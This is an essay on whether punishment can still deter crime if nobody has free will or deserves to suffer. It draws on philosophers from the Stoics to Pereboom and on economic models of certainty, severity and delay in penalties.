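# Punishment and Deterrence Without Free Will, and the Limits of Severity

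## What is punishment for, and what does denying free will deny?

Legal punishment is a burden that a state deliberately places on someone for breaking the criminal law. Its defenders mostly argue either that offenders deserve it or that it prevents crime. The best-known way it might prevent crime is deterrence, in which people hold back from an offence because they fear the penalty. Doubts about free will threaten the first defence more directly. If a theft resulted from causes already in place before the thief was born, it is hard to explain how the thief could deserve to suffer for it. But a threatened penalty can itself be one of the causes that shape what people do, so deterrence may still justify punishment even if no one deserves it. Philosophers disagree about whether it does. A separate dispute, mostly among economists and criminologists, is about how harsh a penalty must be to deter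 anyone.

### The purposes of punishment

*Legal Punishment* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) defines punishment as something authorities intend both as a burden and as condemnation. Income tax takes people's money, but not in order to burden them. A parking ticket is closer to punishment because the council wants to deter drivers, but hardly anyone sees a ticket as public condemnation, so some philosophers call it a mere penalty. The distinction matters less for deterrence. A driver who weighs a ticket against a long walk is making the same kind of calculation as a burglar who weighs a prison term against a haul, so "penalty" can cover both. Where people also fear condemnation, it makes the penalty worse.

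Courts usually work from a list of purposes. In the Australian state of Victoria, a judge may sentence an adult only for one or more of five purposes, according to the Sentencing Advisory Council's *Sentencing Purposes*: just punishment, deterrence, rehabilitation, denunciation and community protection. The British *Sentencing Act 2020*, as Parliament first passed it, has a similar list, but it includes reparation to victims instead of denunciation and treats deterrence as one way to reduce crime. Both lists mix backward-looking aims, which concern the crime already committed, with forward-looking ones, and a single sentence can serve several of them.

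Suppose a man steals a bicycle and a court sends him to prison for six months. A retributivist thinks he should suffer something in proportion to the theft because he committed it, even if nobody ends up any safer. The other purposes are all ways of having fewer stolen bicycles:

- General deterrence prevents crimes by people other than the one punished. Other would-be thieves know of the threat, or hear what happened to this man, and leave bicycles alone.
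- Special deterrence prevents further crimes by the man himself, because he remembers the cell and does not want to go back.
- Incapacitation prevents crimes by physical restraint. For six months he is behind a wall and the bicycles are on the other side of it.
- Reform (or rehabilitation) changes what he wants or what he can do, for instance by treating an addiction that he was stealing to pay for.

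Deterrence, reform and incapacitation are easy to confuse because one prison term might achieve all three. A deterred thief still wants the bicycle but is afraid to take it, while a reformed thief no longer wants it. Incapacitation physically prevents the theft, so it works even on someone whom no threat would frighten.

Some retributivists treat desert as a positive reason to punish. Others treat it only as a limit: the state may punish to prevent crime, but it may punish only people who deserve it, and no more than they deserve. Anyone who gives up desert therefore loses both a familiar reason for punishing and a familiar limit on punishment, and losing the limit may be the harder problem.

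### Determinism and fatalism

Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix every event, including every human act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of Ted, who goes to the fridge for a beer because he is thirsty, the football game is starting, and he has enjoyed other Saturdays like this one. These causes seem more like his reasons for going than a threat to his freedom. But determinism makes the stronger claim that the state of the whole world in 1900, together with the laws of nature, already entails that Ted gets the beer. If the bicycle thief's act was entailed in the same way, it is hard to see how he could deserve punishment for it.

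None of this means that anyone could predict the theft. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow into large ones later, and no finite being inside the world could do the calculation, so a determined act may surprise everybody. Physics also hasn't settled whether determinism is true. Quantum mechanics hasn't refuted it, though many people believe it has. The theory's basic equation is deterministic, and chance enters only on interpretations in which something interrupts the process the equation describes. In 1952 the physicist David Bohm developed a deterministic version of non-relativistic quantum mechanics that makes the same predictions as the standard one, given a suitable assumption about how the particles start out. If such alternatives are always available, experiments may never settle the question.

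Fatalism is the view that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. Its classic expression is the ancient "idle argument" that if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. A fatalist about the bicycle thinks it will be gone by morning whether or not it is locked. A determinist may agree that its fate tonight was settled long ago, but add that if it is still there in the morning, the lock may be the reason. Locks can still prevent theft if determinism is true, and the causal case for threats starts from the same thought.

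The word "fatalism" has other uses, which cause a lot of confusion. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, notes that people sometimes use it for determinism plus a willingness to accept that there is no human freedom. He finds the version on which human action has no influence on the future "barely coherent". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*, philosophers usually mean that we are powerless to do anything other than what we actually do. Using that meaning, the Blog of the APA's *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019) rejects the usual contrast with determinism. It argues instead that fatalism makes no reference to causes, and that some determinists believe in free will but no fatalist does. That seems right about the philosophers' sense. But the everyday sense is the one that would ruin deterrence, because if nothing anyone does makes a difference,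 threats don't either, and determinism does not imply fatalism in that sense.

### Who denies free will, and on what grounds

Most philosophers who argue about free will mean the kind of control over one's actions that moral responsibility requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) sets out two arguments that determinism rules out such control. The first is that if the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, a thief could not have done otherwise. The second is that if conditions before his birth were sufficient for the theft, he was not its ultimate source. The arguments are separate because even someone who could have done otherwise might not be the source of what he did.

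Compatibilists hold that free will and determinism can both be true. Thomas Hobbes thought a man free when he finds "no stop" in doing what he has the will to do. By that standard the thief was free, since he wanted the bicycle and nobody forced him. Older compatibilists argued that he could also have left it alone, because "could have" means only that he would have if he had wanted to. This definition fails in cases like that of Danielle, whose condition makes her incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. She would pick up the blond puppy if she wanted to, but surely she can't. Many later compatibilists stopped defending the ability to do otherwise and argued that responsibility never required it.

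Libertarians (unrelated to the political movement) agree that free will and determinism conflict, but they think we have free will and so reject determinism. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), held that the cause of a free choice must be the person himself. His critics answered that this takes the person out of the natural order of causes.

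A free will sceptic holds that people lack, or are not known to have, the control over their acts that would make them deserve punishment. This is a minority position. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked English-speaking philosophers around the world a hundred questions. On free will, about 59% of 1,758 respondents accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19% libertarianism and 11% no free will, according to PhilPapers' *Free will*. The survey doesn't settle the question, but it is a reason to treat "nobody deserves punishment" as a supposition worth exploring rather than an established result.

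The sceptic's best-known argument against compatibilists comes from the philosopher Derk Pereboom, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes it. A man called Plum kills another, White. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and the programming ensures that he will decide to kill in these circumstances. He still weighs reasons, can generally regulate his behaviour by moral ones, and is not driven by an irresistible desire. Many people doubt that Plum deserves blame. Pereboom then moves by stages to a case in which ordinary causes have replaced the neuroscientists, and challenges the compatibilist to say at which stage Plum becomes blameworthy. Some compatibilists answer that he was blameworthy all along. Others look for a difference between the cases, such as that only the neuroscientists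 had intentions, though it is not obvious why that should affect what Plum deserves. The argument relies on the initial doubt that Plum deserves blame, so people who do not share that doubt have little reason to accept its conclusion.

A sceptic about free will need not be a determinist. Traditional "hard determinists" held that determinism is true and that it excludes free will, but few philosophers now defend that view, mainly because of quantum mechanics. The more common view today is "hard incompatibilism", on which we lack the relevant control whether or not determinism is true. Suppose that the thief's motives left it open whether he would take the bicycle, and that a chance event in his brain tipped the balance. He did not control that event, so it is hard to see how it could make him deserve more than a thief whose act was inevitable. Pereboom and Caruso, in *Hard-Incompatibilist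 Existentialism*, call this the problem of the disappearing agent, because nothing about the person settles which way the decision goes. They concede that a choice with Reid's kind of cause would escape the problem, but they think our best physical theories leave no room for such a cause.

A few philosophers mentioned in PhilPapers' *Free Will Skepticism* argue from luck instead. The weakest version of skepticism needs no view about how the world works. Caruso (2023), in *Rejecting Retributivism*, argues that anyone who wants to inflict serious harm on purpose must meet a high standard of proof, and that no existing defence of free will comes near it. Someone who finds compatibilism rather plausible could still accept this argument.

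These sceptics accept that decisions have effects. Some neuroscientists deny this, or come close to denying it. In Benjamin Libet's experiments in the 1980s, people became aware of an intention to move about 200 milliseconds before moving, but 350 to 400 milliseconds after a build-up of electrical activity in the brain had begun. Libet concluded that the conscious intention came too late to be the cause. Pereboom and Caruso reject this inference because the early activity might be an urge or a preparation rather than a decision, and because the subjects had already formed a conscious intention to move at some point, when they heard the instructions. This matters for deterrence because we usually assume that a threat works when someone thinks about the penalty and decides against the crime, and a sceptic like Pereboom can still accept that account.

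### Basic desert

Sceptics do deny basic desert, the idea that people deserve harm or benefit simply because of what they did, apart from any good that giving it would do. The word "basic" excludes desert that depends on a useful rule. If a town has a useful rule that bicycle thieves pay a fine, then in one sense a thief deserves the fine, but only because the rule is useful and assigns it to him. Sceptics can accept that. To isolate the idea they reject, some sceptics imagine an all-knowing judge who deals with people after they have died, when there is nobody left to deter, protect or reform. If the thief should still fare worse than his honest neighbour, even slightly, only basic desert could explain it.

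Retribution can't justify the thief's six months in prison without basic desert. General deterrence doesn't require desert, because other people's fear of prison depends on what they expect to happen to them, not on whether they would deserve it. Nor does the thief have to deserve prison for the memory of it to deter him or for its walls to hold him, and whether treatment for an addiction works doesn't depend on blame. Denunciation is harder to place. The sceptic must object if the court is declaring that the thief deserves to suffer. But Pereboom and Caruso would accept a court declaring that theft is bad and asking him to account for himself, since they think we can still judge actions good or bad and that "Why did you decide to do that?" remains a fair question.

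This is only how things look at first sight. The fact that prison would prevent thefts does not show that the state may imprison a man who could not have done otherwise. An old objection is that imprisoning him uses him merely as a means to other people's safety. Free will sceptics disagree among themselves about this. Caruso thinks that deterrence theories have serious ethical problems of their own and prefers to model the detention of dangerous people on quarantine. Retributivists reply that desert protected the innocent from being punished whenever that would be useful, and that sceptics have given up that protection.

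### Certainty, severity and swiftness

Penalties also vary in certainty, severity and swiftness, and deterrence may respond differently to each. Certainty, written q in the models, is the chance that an offence is punished. If one bicycle theft in fifty is punished, q is 0.02. Severity, written s, is how bad the penalty is for the person who receives it. This isn't quite the same as the figure in the statute, because a fine that causes one thief hardship can hardly trouble another. Swiftness is how soon the penalty follows the offence. A legislature can raise the maximum sentence with a vote, whereas punishing more thieves takes police, witnesses and court time, which probably helps explain why public argument about deterrence is so often about severity.

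The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that "what justifies punishment?" is several questions, including why a society should have the institution at all and how much punishment it should impose. For people who think that nobody could deserve punishment, these two questions become whether it still has a rational role and how severe it must be to fill that role. Jeremy Bentham, who did not rest punishment on desert, wrote that "all punishment in itself is evil" and that it is admissible only so far as it promises to exclude some greater evil. By that standard, a six-month prison sentence for bicycle theft is justified only if the sixth month prevents some harm that five months would not.

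## Can a threat change behaviour if every act is determined?

Suppose the bicycle thief had known that a neighbour was watching from a window, and that the last man caught stealing in that street got six months. He might well have walked on. Most people would accept this without first asking whether determinism is true, and the causal case for threats needs little more. It has four steps:

1. Whatever a person does has causes.
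2. What the person expects to follow from an act is often among those causes.
3. A penalty that people know about changes what they expect.
4. So a known penalty can change what people do.

None of this requires that the thief could have chosen differently with everything else exactly the same. It does require the second step to be true of enough people enough of the time. That is a psychological claim, and the step is false for some people. Economists have a formula for how heavily an expected penalty counts against the gain from a crime.

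### The lazy argument

The Stoics, a school that Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BC, held that everything happens by fate, by which they meant a sequence of causes. Chrysippus, a later head of the school, called fate "a chain rolling and entangling itself" through an unbroken series of consequences, in a definition that Gellius preserves in *Noctes Atticae*. Chrysippus also insisted that we control our own plans and decisions.

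Opponents attacked the Stoics with the "lazy" or idle argument, according to which a sick man has no reason to see a doctor. Bailly points out in *Stoicism* that the argument can be applied to almost any future event, and that includes crimes. By the same reasoning, if fate has settled that someone will steal a bicycle tonight, someone will steal it whether or not the law threatens thieves.

Cicero, in *de Fato*, written in 44 BC, reports Chrysippus's reply. Some fated events are simple: if Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die then whatever he does. But if Laius is fated to father Oedipus, nobody could sensibly add "whether or not he sleeps with a woman". The two events are "confatal", meaning fated together. Nor could Milo be fated to compete at the Olympic games whether or not he has an opponent. In the same way, a patient's recovery and his visit to the doctor may be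 fated together.

The mistake is in the words "whether or not". The fact that the patient will recover doesn't mean he would have recovered without the doctor. Likewise, the bicycle may still be there in the morning only because of the threat of prison. Chrysippus's reply shows only that threats might work, since some patients would have recovered anyway and some passers-by would have left the bicycle alone without any threat.

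Cicero also records an argument that a modern free will sceptic would recognise. If our appetites come from causes outside our control, we are not responsible for what we do because of them, so praise, blame, honours and punishments are all unjust. Chrysippus answered by comparing people to a cylinder, which needs a push to start moving but rolls because of its own shape. The sight of an unlocked bicycle is like the push, and how the thief responds depends on his character. Cicero thought that Chrysippus ended up affirming necessity in spite of himself, and a sceptic would add that nobody chooses his own character. But even if the comparison fails as a defence of blame, it is useful for understanding deterrence, because a threat is another push whose effect depends on the character of the person who hears it.

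The best-known Stoic story about punishment is in Diogenes Laertius's *Life of Zenon*. Zeno was whipping a slave for theft. The slave said he was fated to steal, and Zeno replied, "Yes, and that you should be beaten." Diogenes was writing some five centuries later, so the exchange may never have happened. Zeno's reply works as a retort because if fate excuses the theft, it excuses the whipping too. But fate would equally excuse whipping a slave who had stolen nothing, so it can't justify the whipping. To justify it, someone would have to add that slaves who expect a beating steal less, which the story doesn't mention. The Stoics didn't think fate was a reason for leniency. According to Diogenes, they never relaxed the penalties fixed by law, and they regarded pity as the mark of a weak mind.

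### From Hobbes to Mill

Thomas Hobbes and John Bramhall, the Bishop of Derry, debated free will in front of the Marquis of Newcastle. In 1645 Bramhall wrote out his side for the marquis to pass on, according to the editor of Bramhall's collected *Works*. One of his objections was that asking for advice would make no sense if causes already determined what you would do. Hobbes answered, according to Pomona College's *Compatibilism and incompatibilism*, that the advice could be one of the causes. Advice then plays the same role as the doctor in the earlier example.

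In *Of Liberty and Necessity*, Hobbes applied the same thought to theft. We punish a thief, he wrote, because theft is harmful and punishing it helps to preserve everyone else. Punishing those who do voluntary harm, "and none else", shapes people's wills into what others would like them to be. Hobbes called harm voluntary if it came from the will, which he defined as the last appetite before action, so the word did not imply free will. Pomona College's *History of Modern Philosophy Spring 2025* quotes him as accepting "I can do if I will" and calling "I can will if I will" an absurd speech. Because voluntary harm comes from the will, a threat has some chance of preventing it. Hobbes also made influencing behaviour part of his definition of punishment. In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, he wrote that harm inflicted by authorities with no intention or possibility of making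 the offender or others more obedient is hostility rather than punishment.

David Hume went further in his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), arguing that laws would be pointless if human actions had no causes, the opposite of what Bramhall feared. A legislator who attaches a penalty to theft relies on fear having a regular influence on people's minds. Without that influence, there would be no reason to expect the penalty to reduce theft.

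John Stuart Mill defended a similar position in 1865 against the philosopher Henry Mansel. Determinists said that the strongest motive governs the will. Mansel objected that we only learn which motive was strongest by seeing which one won, so the claim just means that "the prevailing motive prevails", as quoted in The Spectator's review of Mill's book that June. Mill answered first that we can measure a motive by how pleasant or painful the person expects the result to be. His second answer was that, even if "strongest" only means "the one that wins", it is informative to say that the same motive will win again in the same conditions, just as the heavier of two weights will always lift the other. The second answer is more useful to a legislator, because it implies that if fear of prison outweighs the wish for a bicycle on Monday, it will do so again on Tuesday if nothing relevant has changed.

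### Why deterrence needs regularity

An imaginary fairground machine illustrates what would happen without that regularity. In *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, the physicist Hadley imagines an automaton that pours a cup of tea when someone puts in a coin, and then either drinks it or leaves it on the table. A lever in a sealed box determines whether it drinks. Cogs, a list of random numbers or a quantum event might move the lever. Hadley argues that nobody could tell these apart just by watching what the machine does.

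Someone who wanted to stop the machine drinking wouldn't need to know whether cogs or chance moved the lever, only whether anything outside the box could affect it. Threats are useless if cogs alone or chance alone move the lever. Hadley mentions that the builder could make the lever depend on how light the room is, so that anyone with a lamp could influence how often the machine drinks. A penalty can affect a thief in roughly this way, whether his brain is deterministic or involves some real chance.

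Deterrence doesn't strictly need determinism. Suppose a thousand people each walk past an unlocked bicycle, and a warning sign cuts each person's chance of taking it from 10% to 6%. We should expect about 60 thefts instead of 100, even if nothing about the past determines who will steal. Libertarians about free will can accept this if they think reasons incline people without forcing them. But a threat couldn't influence a choice that had no causes at all, so the more of our choices were uncaused, the less any threat could do.

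### What "would have acted differently" means

When we say that the sign prevented a theft, we compare what happened with what would have happened without the sign. This comparison is compatible with determinism, under which the same past and the same laws always give the same result, because it changes the starting point. We imagine the same street without the sign and ask what the same laws would then have produced. Palmer (2025), in *A Deterministic Model of Free Will*, quotes the physicist John Bell, who thought it a great inconvenience that the real world is "given to us once only". A theory, however, lets us alter an initial condition and calculate what follows.

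The physicist Tim Palmer thinks that ordinary determinism makes such comparisons awkward. Changing one decision today would mean changing something at the Big Bang, and after ten billion years or so the effects of that change would have spread far beyond the decision. This is a problem for anyone who wants a world exactly like ours except for one choice. A criminologist doesn't need such a world and can compare, for example, two similar streets, only one of which has a sign.

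The phrase "could have done otherwise" is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean that the thief could have left the bicycle alone in exactly the same situation, which determinism rules out. It may also mean that he would have left it alone if the situation had been somewhat different. *Determinism and Responsibility*, an essay on the website Naturalism.org, defends holding people accountable on the second reading. If the thief would have behaved better with different expectations, holding him to account now gives him different expectations next time.

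Older compatibilists held that a person could have done something if he would have done it had he wanted to. Danielle is a counterexample, because she would touch a blond dog if she wanted to, but she is unable to touch one because she cannot want to. Deterrence requires no theory of ability, only that a thief would have left a bicycle alone if he had expected prison.

People seem to reason this way whatever they believe about determinism. Rehn (2021), in *Free Will Belief as a Consequence of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, thinks they have to. Reinforcement learning is a method of training computer programs by reward and penalty, and some researchers also use it as a model of human learning. A reward or penalty often comes long after the act that caused it, so the learner has to work out which act was responsible. One good way is to imagine having done something else and ask whether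 the result would have been the same. Rehn suggests that the belief in free will comes from this habit. A thief in his cell who thinks "if I hadn't stolen, I'd be at home" is reasoning this way, and it may well keep him from stealing again even if he could not have done otherwise.

### People whom threats do not influence

Rehn gives an example of how much a threat can change behaviour. Suppose you are standing on a lawn and somebody pleasantly invites you to lift your left arm, but nothing depends on whether you do. At the edge of a cliff, someone will push you off unless you raise it. Rehn converts the value you put on each option into a probability P of choosing it, and measures your "value freedom" by the entropy of those probabilities, H = −Σ P log₂ P. On the lawn, the two options are equally likely and H is 1 bit. On the cliff, if there is a 99% chance that you raise your arm, H is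 about 0.1 bit. A successful threat makes people more predictable, but the same threat would not change the behaviour of a man who doesn't understand the language or whose arm is paralysed.

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Jeremy Bentham listed people whom threats can't deter, and for whom punishment must therefore be "inefficacious". They include infants, the insane, people who had no way of knowing about the law, and people who had no control over their bodies. Moritz Schlick, a German philosopher writing in 1930, made this into a theory of responsibility. He thought that asking who is responsible for a crime means asking whom a penalty must influence to prevent such crimes. The thief's great-grandparents are among the causes of the theft, but a penalty can't influence them. J. J. C. Smart gave a more everyday example in 1961, about a boy who hasn't done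 his homework. Threatening the boy may get it done if he is lazy, but no threat will help if he isn't clever enough to do it.

This lets a sceptic excuse some offenders and not others without mentioning desert. In *Crime and punishment*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, PhilGoetz argued that laws should deter crime and that we should stop "playing the blame game". A commenter, Constant, pointed out that punishing someone whom no threat could have deterred does nothing extra to frighten other people. PhilGoetz agreed, and added to the post that the law therefore needs some notion of culpability after all.

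I think this gives up too much, or at least too quickly, and H. L. A. Hart had explained why decades earlier.

Punishing the insane may still deter other people, even if the threat of punishment has no effect on the insane themselves. A sane thief may hope to pass as mad, and he would lose that hope if the courts accepted no excuses. Another commenter in the LessWrong debate made the same point, that it may be useful to punish people regardless where it is hard to tell who is undeterrable. Deterrence therefore gives some reason to excuse people who do not respond to threats, but not a secure one. Whether punishing them could be just is a separate question.

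Most people are somewhere between the lazy boy and the paralysed man, and prisoners are not a representative sample of them. One commenter cited American studies in which over 60% of released prisoners reoffended, and took this as a sign that deterrence wasn't working very well. The reply was that people who end up in prison are mostly those whom the threat affected least. The same threat may still deter many people outside prison, though a high reoffending rate is not evidence that it does.

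### Why carry out a threat that has failed?

An old complaint about punishment is that it comes too late. If someone steals in May and a court sentences them in June, the sentence can't have been a cause of the theft or have prevented it.

This is true of the sentence, but the threat already existed in April. It didn't deter this man, though it may have deterred others. It is harder to explain why anyone should carry out the threat once it has failed. Often there are forward-looking reasons, since the thief may remember his punishment and other people may hear about it. A LessWrong commenter described a case with fewer such reasons. A man murders his wife and clearly would never murder anyone else, so locking him up costs the state money without preventing further crime by him. Forbidding him to remarry would be far cheaper, but if that were the known penalty, other people might be more willing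 to murder their spouses.

Threats therefore have a credibility problem. The state wants everybody to believe that it will punish, but once a crime has happened, punishment is expensive and painful and cannot undo the crime. If the state decided each case only by what that punishment would achieve, it would sometimes let the offender go, and a would-be offender who realised this would have less to fear.

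The usual solution is commitment, which means arranging things in advance so that backing down later is difficult. A legislature can fix a penalty by statute and leave it to judges who don't have to pay for the prisons. A state that expects to face many more thieves also has a reputation to protect, because letting one off now makes its next threat less believable. Anger may commit individuals in a similar way. Several commenters thought that outrage evolved because it deters. If they are right, part of the reason may be that thieves know an angry man will keep chasing them even when the bicycle isn't worth the effort.

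A commenter, SilasBarta, went further, arguing that the reason to punish need not be any good the punishment later causes, because a society can't enjoy the lower crime that comes from being one that would punish if it lets people off whenever a crime occurs. He called this "subjunctive" deterrence, and another commenter, FAWS, more clearly distinguished it from "causal" deterrence. In subjunctive deterrence, people hold back because they anticipate what their society would do to them, whereas causal deterrence depends on their memory of a particular punishment it carried out.

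The commenters tested this on an imaginary police robot that shoots violent criminals and whose program anyone can read. An evil mastermind reads the program and cancels his plans before the robot has fired a shot. An ordinary hoodlum changes his ways only after seeing other criminals "riddled with bullets". If every criminal were a mastermind, the robot would never need to shoot. Someone then added a bug that prevents the robot from ever loading its gun and is too subtle for the mastermind to spot. The mastermind is still deterred, at least until he notices violent criminals walking around unharmed, but the hoodlum is never deterred because he never sees anyone shot.

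One objection was that the two kinds of deterrence always occur together. The mastermind learned to read programs by experience, and the hoodlum has to form a belief about what the robot would do to him. The objection seems right, and the names are unfortunate, because both kinds work through causes. In the mastermind's case, the robot's program causes his fear now and would cause the shooting later, so the shooting doesn't have to cause anything before it happens. Still, the distinction is worth keeping because it separates threats that someone must sometimes carry out from threats that nobody ever has to carry out.

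Real states are somewhere in between. A new penalty may frighten people before a court has imposed it on anyone, since anybody can read the statute. But people can't know in advance what police and judges will do, so they mostly judge how seriously to take the statute from what happened to earlier offenders. To that extent, a state has an ordinary reason to carry out its threats, which is that people are watching. SilasBarta's reason is needed only when nobody will find out, and it is much more disputable there. People who reject it would say that, once the crime has happened, the only remaining choice is whether to add suffering.

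### Retribution or a teaching signal

Palmer accepts that deterrence and protecting the public are reasons to punish, but writes that "they surely can't be the only reasons". He asks what should have happened if the Allies had caught Hitler alive. Hitler would have had very little chance of regaining power, and executing him would hardly have deterred a future genocidal maniac, who might even welcome execution. For those two purposes, house arrest would have been enough, as it was for Napoleon on St Helena. Yet most people would have been outraged. Palmer thinks that if someone had told them house arrest was the right punishment because the world is deterministic, they would have concluded that it isn't.

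Palmer proposes a different kind of determinism, meant to leave room for punishing Hitler purely as retribution. In his model, past experience sets a number α between 0 and 1, which is the chance that a person will decide to do something. Information from scales below about 10⁻³⁵ metres then settles the decision. This information enters the world only when it is needed, so the Big Bang did not fix the result. Palmer holds a killer responsible if α was well below 1, which he takes to show that the killer had considered the consequences. A four-year-old who fires his father's gun out of curiosity has an α near 1, and a man with a golf-ball-sized tumour in his prefrontal cortex might too, so Palmer holds neither responsible. He does hold responsible a healthy man of 25 who shoots a stranger for fun, because the man must have known the consequences, at least for himself.

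This works rather well as an account of deterrence, because a known penalty is one of the things that could lower α. It gives less support to retribution. The killer did not choose the experiences that set α and does not control the information that settles the matter afterwards, so the problem of the disappearing agent seems to apply here too. The model also oddly implies that a killer who wavered is more clearly responsible than one who was completely resolved. Palmer himself is uneasy about Bashar al-Assad, an eye doctor who became a dictator after his brother died in a car accident, and wonders whether any of us would have been prepared for the decisions Assad faced.

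The Hitler example doesn't depend on the model. Public outrage is some evidence that many people want more from punishment than deterrence, though it is poor evidence about physics. But Palmer dismisses deterrence too quickly. A dictator needs generals and officials, and they may be easier to frighten than he is. If they knew that the worst they faced was quiet exile on an island, some of them might be more willing to help him. Napoleon was sent to St Helena only because he had already escaped from exile on Elba.

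Rehn reaches the opposite conclusion from Palmer. In his view, laws exist because "societies of learning agents" use them to teach each other to behave, and responsibility must look forward. A court works out for a society which acts led to a bad result, as a single learner does for its own acts. A penalty is meant to make similar acts less likely, and it matters little whether the offender was free in the sense that physics might rule out.

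Rehn imagines an investor who finds that one of his assets has crashed overnight and blames his choice of tie. A court that convicts the wrong man makes a similar mistake, and anyone who finds out learns that keeping the law is no protection. The analogy suggests a reason for caring about guilt, though Rehn offers no evidence about real courts, and the reason disappears if nobody finds out. Rehn also can't say that Hitler should suffer for what he did, only that letting him live comfortably might teach other people the wrong lesson. Palmer would want Hitler punished even if nobody were left to learn from it.

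## How does a penalty enter a model of choice?

Suppose a bicycle is worth 100 to a thief, in the same units as the penalty, and courts punish one theft in fifty. A penalty of 100 would equal the gain from one theft but average only 2 per theft. Stealing would stop being worthwhile only if the penalty were above 5,000.

### The offending condition

The idea is much older than the algebra. In the eighteenth century, the Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria wrote in *Of Crimes and Punishments* that a punishment works if its evil exceeds the good that the criminal expects from the crime. He said this calculation had to include how certain the punishment was and the loss of the expected gain. He called anything harsher "superfluous, and therefore tyrannical".

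Jeremy Bentham set out numbered rules for punishment in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. The first is that the value of the punishment must at least outweigh the profit of the offence. He wrote "value" rather than "quantity" because punishment is usually less certain than the profit and comes later, and only extra severity can make up for that. *The Rationale of Punishment*, also by Bentham, defines profit as any advantage, "real or apparent", that motivated the offence, so the thrill of stealing a bicycle counts along with the bicycle's resale price.

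Bentham wanted the punishment for habitually forging coins to outweigh the profit of the earlier forgeries that probably went undetected. The rule is less harsh than it sounds, because a forger caught one time in ten makes ten profits for every punishment. The penalty therefore has to exceed ten profits, which is the same figure as one profit divided by the 10% chance of punishment. Bentham listed separate corrections for low certainty and for habit, and a legislator who applied both would count the undetected forgeries twice.

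The economist Gary Becker put the comparison into modern form in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), which he described as a "resurrection" of Beccaria's and Bentham's approach. In Becker's model, a person offends if the expected utility of doing so is greater than what the same time and effort would bring him elsewhere. Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome to him, weighted by its probability. Let g be the thief's gain over his best lawful alternative. He ends up with g if he escapes and g − s if he doesn't, so if he cares only about the average, the theft is worth

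(1 − q)g + q(g − s) = g − qs

and he steals when g is greater than qs. If he also has to give the bicycle back, that loss is part of s.

Becker put a monetary value on a prison sentence by adding the earnings a prisoner loses to the value he places on his lost freedom and comforts. Six months in prison therefore costs more for someone with a well-paid job. On this view, people who become criminals have the same basic motivation as everyone else, but their costs and benefits differ.

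### A rule without free will or desert

The offending condition has no term for free will, and it is deterministic, because the same g, q and s always produce the same decision. Bentham would probably have accepted this. *The Utilitarian Theory of Punishment*, a modern selection from his *Introduction*, opens with his claim that pain and pleasure "determine what we shall do". The condition is an assumption about how people choose, so it isn't evidence for determinism, but a free will sceptic can use it without changing it.

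The model also leaves out desert, although it still matters whether courts punish the right people. Suppose they also punish people who have stolen nothing, with probability r. Honest people then face an expected penalty of rs, and a thief who knows this will steal when g exceeds (q − r)s. If q is 0.2 and r is 0.05, wrongful punishment removes a quarter of the deterrent. If r equals q, punishment deters nobody, however severe it is. This quantifies Rehn's point about courts that convict the wrong man.

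The condition predicts who will stop when q or s changes and g stays the same. If it didn't, Mansel's complaint about "the prevailing motive prevails" would apply here too.

### From one thief to a population

A legislator can't measure each person's g, but may have some idea of how gains vary from person to person. *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment* (Durlauf and Nagin, 2009) compares committing a crime to buying a lottery ticket. People value the possible results differently, and adding up everyone who finds the ticket worth buying gives the crime rate.

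Suppose that gains run evenly from 0 to 100 across a population, and that q is 0.2. Everyone whose gain exceeds 0.2 times the severity offends:

| Severity (s) | Expected penalty (qs) | Share who offend | Share who receive the penalty | Average penalty per head of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 80% | 16% | 16 |
| 250 | 50 | 50% | 10% | 25 |
| 400 | 80 | 20% | 4% | 16 |
| 500 | 100 | none | none | 0 |

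Every 5 units of extra severity deter another 1% of the population, and the people who still offend are those with the most to gain. At a severity of 500 nobody is left to deter, so that is the saturation point in this example. Raising certainty would work just as well. If severity stayed at 100 and q rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the expected penalty would be 50 and half the population would offend.

A severity of 400 prevents four times as many offences as a severity of 100, but the last column shows the same total punishment for both, because fewer people are left to punish at 400. This should interest anyone who thinks that nobody deserves to suffer, since a harsher threat can sometimes mean less suffering overall. But each person punished at 400 suffers four times as much, and the result depends on the threat working as well as the model assumes.

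People may also differ in patience. *The Optimal Deterrence of Crime* (Wang and Pei, 2019) applies to drink-driving a model in which the offender divides the weight of a penalty by 1 + kt, where t is the delay before the penalty arrives and k measures impatience. If k is 1 per year, a fine due in a year counts half as much as one due today. Wang and Pei's survey of 207 people found a cluster who didn't discount the future at all. Among the rest, high levels of impatience were rarer than low ones. Bentham's remedy for delay was extra severity. In Wang and Pei's model, making up for a delay takes more extra prison time when the offender is more impatient.

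### When people copy each other

So far each person has done the calculation alone. People may instead copy whoever seems to be doing well, in which case the share of offenders, x, changes over time. Evolutionary game theorists describe this with the replicator equation, in which a behavior spreads if it does better than average.

Suppose that everyone has the same gain. Offenders get g − qs on average and everyone else gets 0, so the average for the whole population is x(g − qs). Offenders are ahead of that average by (1 − x)(g − qs). Multiplying by x, the share of people there are to copy, gives the rate of change:

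dx/dt = x(1 − x)(g − qs)

apart from a constant that sets the speed. The x(1 − x) part means that behaviour changes fastest when the population is evenly split. If nobody steals there is no thief to copy, and if everybody steals there is nobody left to convert. Whether theft spreads or dies out depends only on whether g is greater than qs.

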